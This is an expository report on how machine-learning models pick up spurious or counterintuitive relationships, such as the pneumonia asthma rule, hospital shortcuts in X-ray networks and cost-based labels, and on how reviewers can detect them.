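# Detecting spurious and counterintuitive causal relationships learned by machine-learning models

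## What it means for a model to learn a false or surprising relationship

A machine-learning model learns to predict an outcome from records of past cases, rather than by following rules that somebody wrote. Some of the relationships it learns hold in those records but fail when people act on the predictions, while others look wrong to an expert but are right. Telling these apart before anyone relies on the model is a recurring problem in medicine, image recognition and language processing. A pneumonia study from the 1990s shows why it is hard.

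### The asthma rule

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whose risk of death was low enough for doctors to treat them at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared how well eight statistical and machine-learning methods predicted which patients would die, using the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 findings, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

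One of the eight methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for rules of the form "if these findings, then this outcome". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) prints two of its unremarkable rules, that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk, and that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the learner also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

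Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the researchers asked the doctors on the project about the rule that asthmatics were at lower risk. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and the treatment works so well that fewer of them die. The rule described the records correctly, but it was dangerous as a guide to who could go home, because the asthmatics had survived thanks to the care that a "low risk" label would have taken away.

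(A caution about the evidence. The project's own papers of 1995 and 1997 list asthma as an input but do not print the rule, so the story rests on what Caruana, a member of the project, wrote two decades later. He and his colleagues did find the same pattern when they re-analysed the data in 2015. The explanation remains the doctors' informed guess.)

The project had also trained a neural network, a model with several hundred adjustable weights and no readable rules. Caruana and colleagues use AUC to compare it with logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. The network's advantage varied a good deal with the data. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the data described above, the gap was only about 0.02, and Cooper and colleagues found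 the error rates of all eight models within one percentage point of each other.

The team decided against using the network on patients anyway. They knew several ways to correct the asthma rule, but they did not know what else the network had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive treatment, and the network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. Nobody could inspect the network to check. The team instead used logistic regression, which had learned the same association with asthma but represented it as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

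### What training rewards

A predictive model is a function: findings go in and a number comes out, here the probability of death. Training means adjusting the function's parameters, over and over, so that the numbers come closer to what happened to the patients in the training data. Closeness is all that counts. Take squared error as the measure, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of some group of patients died. If the model gives everyone in the group the probability $p$, its average squared error is

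$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

which is smallest when $p = q$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if treated at home, 6% would die in intensive care, and hospitals put all of them in intensive care. The records then show a death rate of 6%. A model that predicts 6% for asthmatics has a mean squared error of 0.0564, while one that predicts 20% has an error of 0.0760. Training to reduce this error therefore pushes the model towards 6%, although a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs the 20% figure.

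Models learn associations, not causes. Two things are associated if they tend to vary together, whereas one causes the other if changing it changes the other. Training data record a situation in which nobody changed anything on purpose. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) adds that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training data perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training produces. Cooper and colleagues, two of whose eight methods searched for causal structure, noted that several causal diagrams can be equivalent for predicting who dies. The choice between them matters once someone asks what a treatment would do.

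People often confuse whether an input changes a model's output with whether the factor it represents changes the outcome in the world. Anyone who can run the model can test the effect on the output by switching asthma from "yes" to "no" in a patient's record, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the predicted risk changes. In a model with the asthma rule, it goes up. This shows that the asthma input affects the model's prediction, but not how asthma affects people. Finding that out requires an experiment, or knowledge of how the disease and the hospitals work. Cooper and colleagues considered the ideal experiment, which would randomly assign pneumonia patients to hospital or home, and dismissed it as unethical.

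An input can raise a model's prediction without causing the predicted outcome. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days, and it gave one patient a 93% chance. Large doses of cancer drugs, including etoposide and doxorubicin, accounted for much of that figure. The doses were presumably high because the cancer was not responding, and nobody would infer that withholding the drugs keeps patients out of hospital.

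There are several ways an input can predict an outcome without causing it. The two may share a common cause, called a confounder. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tide and night light vary together though neither influences the other. The input may also be a proxy, which stands in for an unmeasured or removed variable. In the pneumonia records, asthma stood in for fast and aggressive treatment, which was not among the 46 findings.

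A shortcut is an easily learned cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Bell and Wang cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a network meant to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The network had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, which helped predict how common the disease was.

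Errors of this kind are nicknamed after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was responding to its questioners' involuntary body language. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that modern models are prone to the same kind of error.

### Spurious, counterintuitive, both or neither

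Here, a spurious relationship means an association that a model uses and that held in its training data, but that does not hold in the setting or for the purpose in which people will use the model. A counterintuitive relationship is one that contradicts what people who know the domain expect. A relationship can be spurious, counterintuitive, both or neither, because the first property depends on the world and the intended use, while the second depends on somebody's beliefs.

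In the 2015 pneumonia model, predicted risk climbs steeply as breathing rate rises from 28 to 60 breaths a minute (a healthy adult takes 16 to 20). This relationship is true, and doctors would expect it. The model also learned that asthma lowers risk, which is surprising and, for deciding which patients can go home, false.

The readmission model learned a relationship that is surprising but apparently true. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it, even though someone who comes to the hospital twice a week is plainly ill. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the steady care these patients, many of them on dialysis, get outside the wards. If they are right, the relationship is sound for predicting who will be readmitted. But a hospital that used it to decide which dialysis patients could manage with fewer visits would repeat the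 asthma mistake.

A learned relationship can also be false even though everyone expects it. A likely example in the pneumonia data involves blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value that can rise with kidney damage or heart failure. The model assigns low risk to values below 30 and higher risk to values from 50 to 200, in line with medical knowledge. But most patients have a recorded value of zero, which the database used both for normal results and for results missing from the chart. Caruana and colleagues suspect that doctors had simply not ordered the test for patients who looked healthy. Part of the low risk at the bottom of the curve would then reflect doctors' impressions of their patients rather than urea levels. If a clinic ran the model before any blood results came back, every patient, including the very sick, would have a value of zero and get the same reduction in predicted risk.

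A reviewer who looks for surprises in this model will notice asthma but overlook the zeros. Looking for surprises is a reasonable way to find errors that contradict the reviewer's beliefs, but it cannot find errors that fit them. To find those, someone has to ask how each value got into the records and whether it will get there the same way once the model is in use.

### Why a good test score does not settle it

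The standard way to check a model is a held-out test, in which developers train the model on part of the data and score it on the rest. Cooper and colleagues randomly assigned 9,847 patients to training and 4,352 to testing. This kind of test reveals when a model has merely memorised its training cases.

Evaluating the model on test patients could not have exposed the asthma rule. Those patients came from the same hospitals in the same period, and the asthmatics among them had presumably received the same fast treatment. In the invented example, predicting 6% scores better than predicting 20% on the test patients for the same reason as in training, so correcting the model would make its test score worse.

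The researchers knew about the gap in general terms. They acknowledged that, because all their patients had been in hospital, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthmatics. Ambrosino and colleagues gave the same warning about their rules and planned to check them on data that included outpatients. Cooper and colleagues thought high accuracy was probably necessary for a useful decision aid, but not sufficient. They proposed a trial that would give the model to some doctors but not others and compare how their patients fared.

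External validation, a test on data from another place, time or population than the training data, is stricter. It has a good chance of exposing a model's reliance on the X-ray token, because another hospital's technicians may place the token elsewhere. It might well miss the asthma rule, because if hospitals in the next state also rush asthmatics into intensive care, the rule will predict well there too. External validation helps only if the new data differ in whatever made the association hold.

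### The dispute over the word "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is not causal and arises from chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 machine-learning papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers rarely discuss causes directly. Some call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task. Others do so because it fails to generalise to new data, because a human would not use it, or because it does harm.

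These senses can conflict. A model that screens job applications as an experienced recruiter would is human-like, and it may be harmful because it reproduces recruiters' prejudices. If generalisation means that a correlation must hold in all possible data, then every correlation is spurious, because one can always imagine data in which it fails.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a restaurant review to distinguish the causal sense from the statistical one. In his example, both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive reviews in the training data. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Both words therefore predict the label, but only "amazing" affects it. Eisenstein acknowledges that the two senses often identify the same cases, because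 non-causal associations tend to be the fragile ones. It is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. His main conclusion is that any meaningful definition requires domain knowledge, because almost every word correlates with the label to some extent.

Ye and colleagues call features spurious because their link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift. This report uses a similar definition but also considers the model's intended use. We prefer it to the causal definition, which misjudges two of the cases above. The causal definition would call the link between tides and night light spurious because neither causes the other, but the moon will keep affecting both, so the brightness of the night would predict the tides reasonably well. The causal definition makes the opposite mistake with asthma. Treatment is not a confounder in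 that case, because it comes after the asthma. If the doctors' explanation is right, asthma led to fast treatment, which saved patients, so strictly speaking asthma helped cause the lower death rate in those hospitals. The rule is spurious because the plan was to use it to decide who gets treatment. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting costs would make better financial decisions with the asthma pattern left in.

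## How such relationships get into a model

The asthma rule came from the way hospitals treated their patients. Misleading associations can enter a model in several other ways, and a reviewer who knows how one got in can often tell which checks will detect it. Most come from the data, but training also contributes because it tends to favor the easiest cue available.

### Treatment that hides risk

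The model learned the asthma rule because staff treat patients with a known risk more intensively, and the records show these patients' lower death rate but not the treatment.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients when they get no intensive care. Intensive care cuts either risk to a quarter, so to 5% and 2.5%. Hospitals give it to 90% of asthmatics and 10% of the others. The death rates in the records are then

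$$\text{asthma: } 0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 6.5\%$$

$$\text{no asthma: } 0.1 \times 2.5\% + 0.9 \times 10\% = 9.25\%$$

The group at double the risk looks about 30% safer.

If hospitals treated only half of the asthmatics this way, the recorded rates would be 12.5% for asthmatics and 9.25% for other patients. Asthma would then look dangerous, as doctors expect, but the model would estimate that it raises the risk by about a third, when it actually doubles it. A reviewer looking for surprising relationships would miss this error. Asthma would appear to lower the risk only if hospitals treated more than about 72% of asthmatics this way.

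Splitting the invented patients by treatment reveals the true pattern, in which asthmatics die at twice the rate of the others both in intensive care (5% against 2.5%) and outside it (20% against 10%). Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Splitting real records rarely works this well, because doctors also send the sickest patients to intensive care, so the treated and untreated groups differ in ways that nobody recorded.

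### Common causes

Severe illness can act as a confounder, or common cause, in X-ray data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the study of the metal token described earlier, used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At one of them, Mount Sinai in New York, most images came from portable scanners, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Severe illness makes both a portable scan and pneumonia more likely. The scanner does not cause pneumonia, but a network could learn to assign a higher risk to any image from a portable machine.

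Zech and colleagues raised this as a possibility but did not show that their own network did it. They did show that the images contain the necessary information. They trained a network to tell portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

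A model that relied on whether a scan came from a portable scanner might do well in external validation, since other hospitals also take scanners to their sickest patients. But it would be little help to a doctor who already knows that the patient is too ill to move, and it would start making errors if a hospital began using portable scanners for everyone.

### Selection into the data

Two things that are unrelated in the population can become associated in a dataset if both affect who is included. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, because two causal arrows run into it, and they call the distortion from selecting on it collider bias.

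Suppose asthma has no effect on the risk of dying from pneumonia. Of every 100 pneumonia patients, with or without asthma, 20 have severe cases, each with a 20% risk of death, and 80 have mild cases, each with a 2% risk. A hospital admits all the severe cases and, as a precaution, all the asthmatics, but only a quarter of the mild cases without asthma. Its records then include all 100 asthmatics, of whom 5.6 die on average, a rate of 5.6%. They include only 40 of the 100 other patients, half of them severe cases, and 4.4 of these die on average, a rate of 11%, so asthma appears to halve the risk of death.

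If a model had an exact record of severity, asthma would not improve its predictions here, because patients with and without asthma die at the same rate within each level of severity. Selection misleads a model through differences in severity that the records don't capture.

The 1990s pneumonia data may be a real example of selection. All the patients were in hospital, and the doctors attributed the asthma rule to early arrival and prompt admission as well as good treatment. If hospitals admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia than other people, the data would show fewer deaths among asthmatics even if intensive care did nothing for them. The doctors' explanation does not separate the effect of admission from that of treatment, and both may have contributed.

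Better training does not help with selection bias, because the model that scores best on the available data has to contain a spurious association. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) lists selection bias among the situations where this is true.

### A label that measures something else

The label is the outcome a model learns to predict. The outcome people care about is often hard to measure, so developers choose a close substitute that is already in the records. The model then also learns whatever causes the substitute to differ from that outcome.

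The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and label for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the next year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

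The cost of a patient's care tracks how ill the patient is, but it also depends on whether the patient gets care. Obermeyer and colleagues list reasons why Black patients might get less care even when insured, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat them. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank Black patients below White patients who are just as ill.

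Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, one by one, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

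Testing the algorithm against its own label, cost, would have revealed little wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to have costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. To find the error, someone has to ask what the label is supposed to stand for and then compare the scores with a measure of health.

The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the label reduced accuracy only a little. Patients in the total-cost model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those in the chronic-conditions model's top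 3%.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme but did not correct much of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each band of scores. The paper credits the doctors with a small correction, but its own test gives no evidence that the difference was more than chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure.

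### Shortcuts from hospitals and equipment

When developers pool data from several places, a model can use the place each example came from as a shortcut. A hospital's scanners and software affect how its images look, and the hospital also determines which patients are in them. The hospital is therefore another common cause, but it gets its own heading because using this cue improves a model's accuracy on pooled data so much.

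Suppose two hospitals each contribute 100 images, of which 40 are positive at hospital A and 5 at hospital B. A model has learned to recognise the hospital and nothing else, so it gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one. The model's AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs that it ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. There are 45 positives and 155 negatives, which makes 6,975 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly when the positive comes from A and the negative from B (40 × 95 = 3,800 pairs), and wrongly in the opposite case (5 × 60 = 300 pairs). The other 2,875 pairs are ties. So

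$$\text{AUC} = \frac{3{,}800 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2{,}875}{6{,}975} \approx 0.75$$

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. On pooled data, its AUC could be mistaken for moderate skill, even though the model has learned nothing about disease.

Zech and colleagues found a more extreme version of this in real data. Pneumonia was reported in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from both, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.802 and 0.750, respectively, on images from their own hospital. Pooling the data had made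 the network almost no better at finding pneumonia within a hospital, so most of the apparent gain came from telling the hospitals apart.

On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, the pooled network scored 0.815, down sharply from 0.931 but close to its best score within a single hospital. Recognising the hospital could no longer raise its score on this outside data.

Part of the gap in pneumonia rates came from differences in labelling. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, while the labelling rules for the other two datasets were stricter.

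To check that the difference in rates was responsible, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
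| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to score on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the results for all four unbalanced sets were in the same direction.

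Cropping out the metal token would not have solved the problem. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect that the network detects small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images, which no human reader would notice.

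### Information that will not be there

Leakage means the training data contain information that will not be available when someone uses the model. The most obvious form is a column that staff fill in after the outcome, such as a discharge code in a model meant to run at admission. Subtler forms arise because doctors act on their suspicions and those actions are recorded in the data.

For example, doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by putting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the tube. A network can learn to find the tube, which is much more obvious than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network, used in an emergency department, could miss a collapsed lung in patients who have not been treated yet and so have no tube.

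D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs do not show, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse on those photographs. But the network is meant to help decide whether a lesion is suspicious, before any ink has been drawn.

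Held-out tests cannot reveal either problem, because the tubes and the ink are in the test images too. The most direct check is to find out when each input was created and whether it could exist when the model makes its prediction.

Leakage can also occur between the training and test data. The NIH collection has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. If developers split the images at random, many patients will have images in both sets, and a network can score well on the test by recognising patients from the training data. Zech and colleagues avoided this at the two hospitals that supplied patient identifiers by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

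### Chance patterns in small groups

Some associations in the training data arise by chance. Suppose a rare condition carries a true 10% risk of death, and 20 patients in the data have it. The probability that none of them died is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If the data contain 50 such conditions, around six will show no deaths, and a model flexible enough to treat each condition separately may learn that those six protect patients completely.

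A held-out test is better suited to chance patterns than to the other routes, since luck seldom repeats itself. But a small group is small in the test data as well. With ten test patients, there is still a 35% chance of seeing no deaths. And the overall score hardly registers what happens to them. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write a model's overall error as

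$$R = \sum_G \pi_G R_G$$

where $\pi_G$ is the share of people in group $G$ and $R_G$ is the error in that group. A model that is wrong about half of a group comprising 1% of patients adds only half a percentage point to its overall error. In their own tests on intensive-care records, a model trained in the standard way was right 80.0% of the time on average and 72.1% of the time in its worst group, where the groups were combinations of race and gender. (Chance need not be the reason for that gap.) They add that the groups that matter may be unlabelled, or unknown until the model is in use.

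Chance can also make a reviewer see a flaw that isn't there. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. The copies differed only in some random starting values, but their accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall. To see how much of this was noise, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels at random and measured the variation again. Accuracy varied about as much in the shuffled groups as in the real ones for three skin types, including the darkest they examined, which had 109 images. Only one type, with 798 images, varied more than chance would readily explain, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

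### Why training prefers the simple cue

A dataset usually contains both a misleading cue and the real signal. Models often rely on the cue, partly because neural networks learn simple features first, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. A zero always appeared with a car and a one always with a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. Every network they trained used only the digit, and swapping the photograph for a different one did not change the predictions. This remained true when they used larger networks or tried several standard remedies.

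A toy model shows how a cue that is sometimes wrong can win against a signal that never is. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), each case has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two inputs. The core input is $\beta_c y$, which always has the right sign. The spurious input is $\beta_s a$, where $a$ matches the label with probability $\alpha$. The numbers $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ set how strongly each input shows up in the data. The spurious feature dominates when

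$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Each side is the average product of one input and the label. For a linear model whose weights start at zero, these averages determine how much each weight grows in the first step of training. If the cue is twice as strong as the signal and right 95% of the time, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 1, so the cue's weight grows more. The two weights would grow equally if the cue were wrong 25% of the time.

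*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that early in training, networks learn whatever varies most in the raw data, whether or not it is relevant. Its test images were digits coloured red or green to match the label 90% of the time, and colour accounted for more of the variation between images than digit shape did.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a network that learns a shortcut early does not later catch up on the real signal. They analyse a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way on small batches of data. Each case is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is useful alone. The third entry is a shortcut that nearly always equals the label.

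The network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially at first, and the network soon classifies most cases correctly and with confidence. Training corrects a model in proportion to its remaining errors, so the corrections become too small for the network to learn the pair of entries. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that, as the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on cases where the shortcut is right and 0% on cases where it is wrong. Without the shortcut, the same kind of network would have learned the true rule from the same amount of data.

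The proof covers a small network and artificial data, and it requires the exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that when a fixed share of cases breaks the shortcut, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut as well.

This raises the question of whether more data would help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it can help or harm. They treat learning as compression: a learner looks for the shortest description of the training labels, which consists of a description of the model plus a correction for everything the model fails to predict. The first part is a fixed cost, and the second grows with the number of cases $N$. The learner in effect minimises

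$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of model $p$ in bits and $D(p)$ is the extra cost per case of its imperfect predictions.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per case, while the real signal takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. A third model takes 5,000 bits and wastes nothing, because it has memorised the quirks of each hospital in the training data. The shortcut gives the shortest description up to 4,500 cases, and the memorised model does above 40,000, though it may fail at any hospital outside the training data. The learner relies on the real signal, as its developers wanted, only between 4,500 and 40,000 cases.

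Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits that carried both a misleading colour and watermarks specific to each source. They report that networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. Real networks are not ideal compressors, and nobody can determine the two thresholds from a hospital's dataset in advance. But the argument suggests that adding more X-rays from the same hospitals won't fix a site shortcut. Adding hospitals is more promising, because it makes the real signal a better predictor relative to the shortcut.

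### Equal scores, different models

Networks trained on the same data often make different mistakes, although simplicity bias suggests they should all make the same one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Even the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training cases, may determine which of these models the developers get.

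In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks reveal this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.45$ with $D = 4$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, so even careful fitting to the early data cannot distinguish them. Yet about 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case, and about 12% in the second.

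The same thing happened in models that the researchers built for practical use, though these date from around 2020 and are well behind current systems. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. The copies scored about the same on the usual test images, but their scores varied significantly more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The researchers also trained 100 copies of another model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

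One example is a model for predicting acute kidney injury, trained on the records of 703,782 American veterans. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in the morning as part of a routine panel, and a test at another hour often means that staff are watching the patient more closely. The timing of a test therefore helps predict risk, but it reflects a particular hospital's routines as much as the state of the patient's kidneys.

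D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and all of them scored within about two points of each other on the usual test. They then shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread apart. Two versions that differed only in their seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed involved different patients or different moments in the two versions. (Kidney function does vary somewhat over the day, so the timing is not purely administrative.)

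D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the surgical ink, where a model must use the misleading cue to get the best possible score. In those cases, retraining with a new seed will reproduce the flaw, and only different data or a different label will remove it. In an underspecified problem, a sound model with an equally good score may exist, but the developers need a further test to find it. The result applies only to the trained copy that was tested, because a copy retrained on new records can match the old score while relying on different cues. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the test whenever the model is retrained.

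## Preparing the review: intended use, expected relationships and data

Reviewers can do much of their work before looking inside the model. A reviewer who inspects the model first has nothing to compare it with, and people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any relationship once they have seen it.

### The decision the model will inform

A model that suits one decision can be dangerous for another. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana discusses a pneumonia model that predicts lower risk for patients with asthma, chest pain, heart disease or even an obstructed airway. He considers the model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

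For example, in the previous section's invented data, only 6.5% of asthmatics died, because hospitals gave 90% of them intensive care. An insurer with 1,000 such patients should expect 65 deaths if hospitals keep treating them the same way. But if hospitals stopped giving asthmatics intensive care because of the low death rate, about 200 of the 1,000 would die.

The insurer needs what van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the risk "under current care". A doctor choosing a treatment needs the risk with that treatment and the risk without it. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana claimed that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. (This is an expert's impression, not a count.)

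The reviewer therefore starts by writing down who the model is for, when it makes its prediction, what the user can then do, and what care the patient is assumed to receive. For pneumonia, the statement might read: "When an adult with pneumonia arrives at the hospital, estimate the probability that they would die if treated at home, to help the doctor decide whether to admit them."

Comparing this statement with the 46 inputs that Caruana and colleagues list raises questions about two of them, "admitted through ER" and "re-admission to hospital", because neither is settled while the doctor is still deciding whether to admit the patient. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) recommends specifying a model's purpose from the outset, and points out that an algorithm cannot identify on its own which variables come after the decision.

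Adding treatment to the inputs does not solve the problem. PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives a risk of 11%. Changing the medication input to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that this is no reason for her to stop taking the drugs. People in the data who took them probably did so because of earlier high blood pressure, which raised their risk and was not among the inputs.

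Sometimes the data cannot support the decision a model is meant to inform. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that built models for patients on ECMO, a form of heart-lung support. The stated main aim of 11 studies was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO, but all 58 used data only from patients who had received it.

Writing the statement takes little effort, though it may reveal that the project needs different data. The statement also goes out of date once doctors act on the predictions, because doing so changes the care that the predictions were based on.

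### Drawing the causes

A causal diagram is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The reviewer draws one with people who know the domain and the institutions that produced the data. For asthma, the diagram needs at least two routes:

- asthma → death
- asthma → fast, intensive treatment → death

The first route raises the risk of death and the second lowers it. If treatment is not among a model's inputs, the model can learn only the combined effect of the two routes. A reviewer who has drawn the second route knows before seeing any results that asthma might look protective.

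A diagram can also explain a result that seems absurd. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely to die of covid-19 than non-smokers with the same values on the other inputs. The study warned against interpreting this as cause and effect, but van Geloven and colleagues report that the result almost led France to leave smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

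Their diagram shows two possible explanations. The model included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it attributed the harm that smoking does through the disease to the disease itself. An unmeasured factor, such as a genetic one, may also make both respiratory disease and death from covid-19 more likely. Among people with respiratory disease, non-smokers are more likely to have that factor, since smoking cannot explain their disease, and this makes not smoking look riskier than it is.

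Software can draft a causal diagram for an expert to correct. For a study of oxygen therapy in intensive care, *Structural Causal Model with Expert Augmented Knowledge* (2020) used a majority vote to combine the arrows that several algorithms found in the data. The researchers then reviewed each arrow with a critical-care physician, who could keep, reverse or remove it. This saves the expert time, but someone correcting a draft may be slower to notice a missing variable than someone drawing the diagram from scratch.

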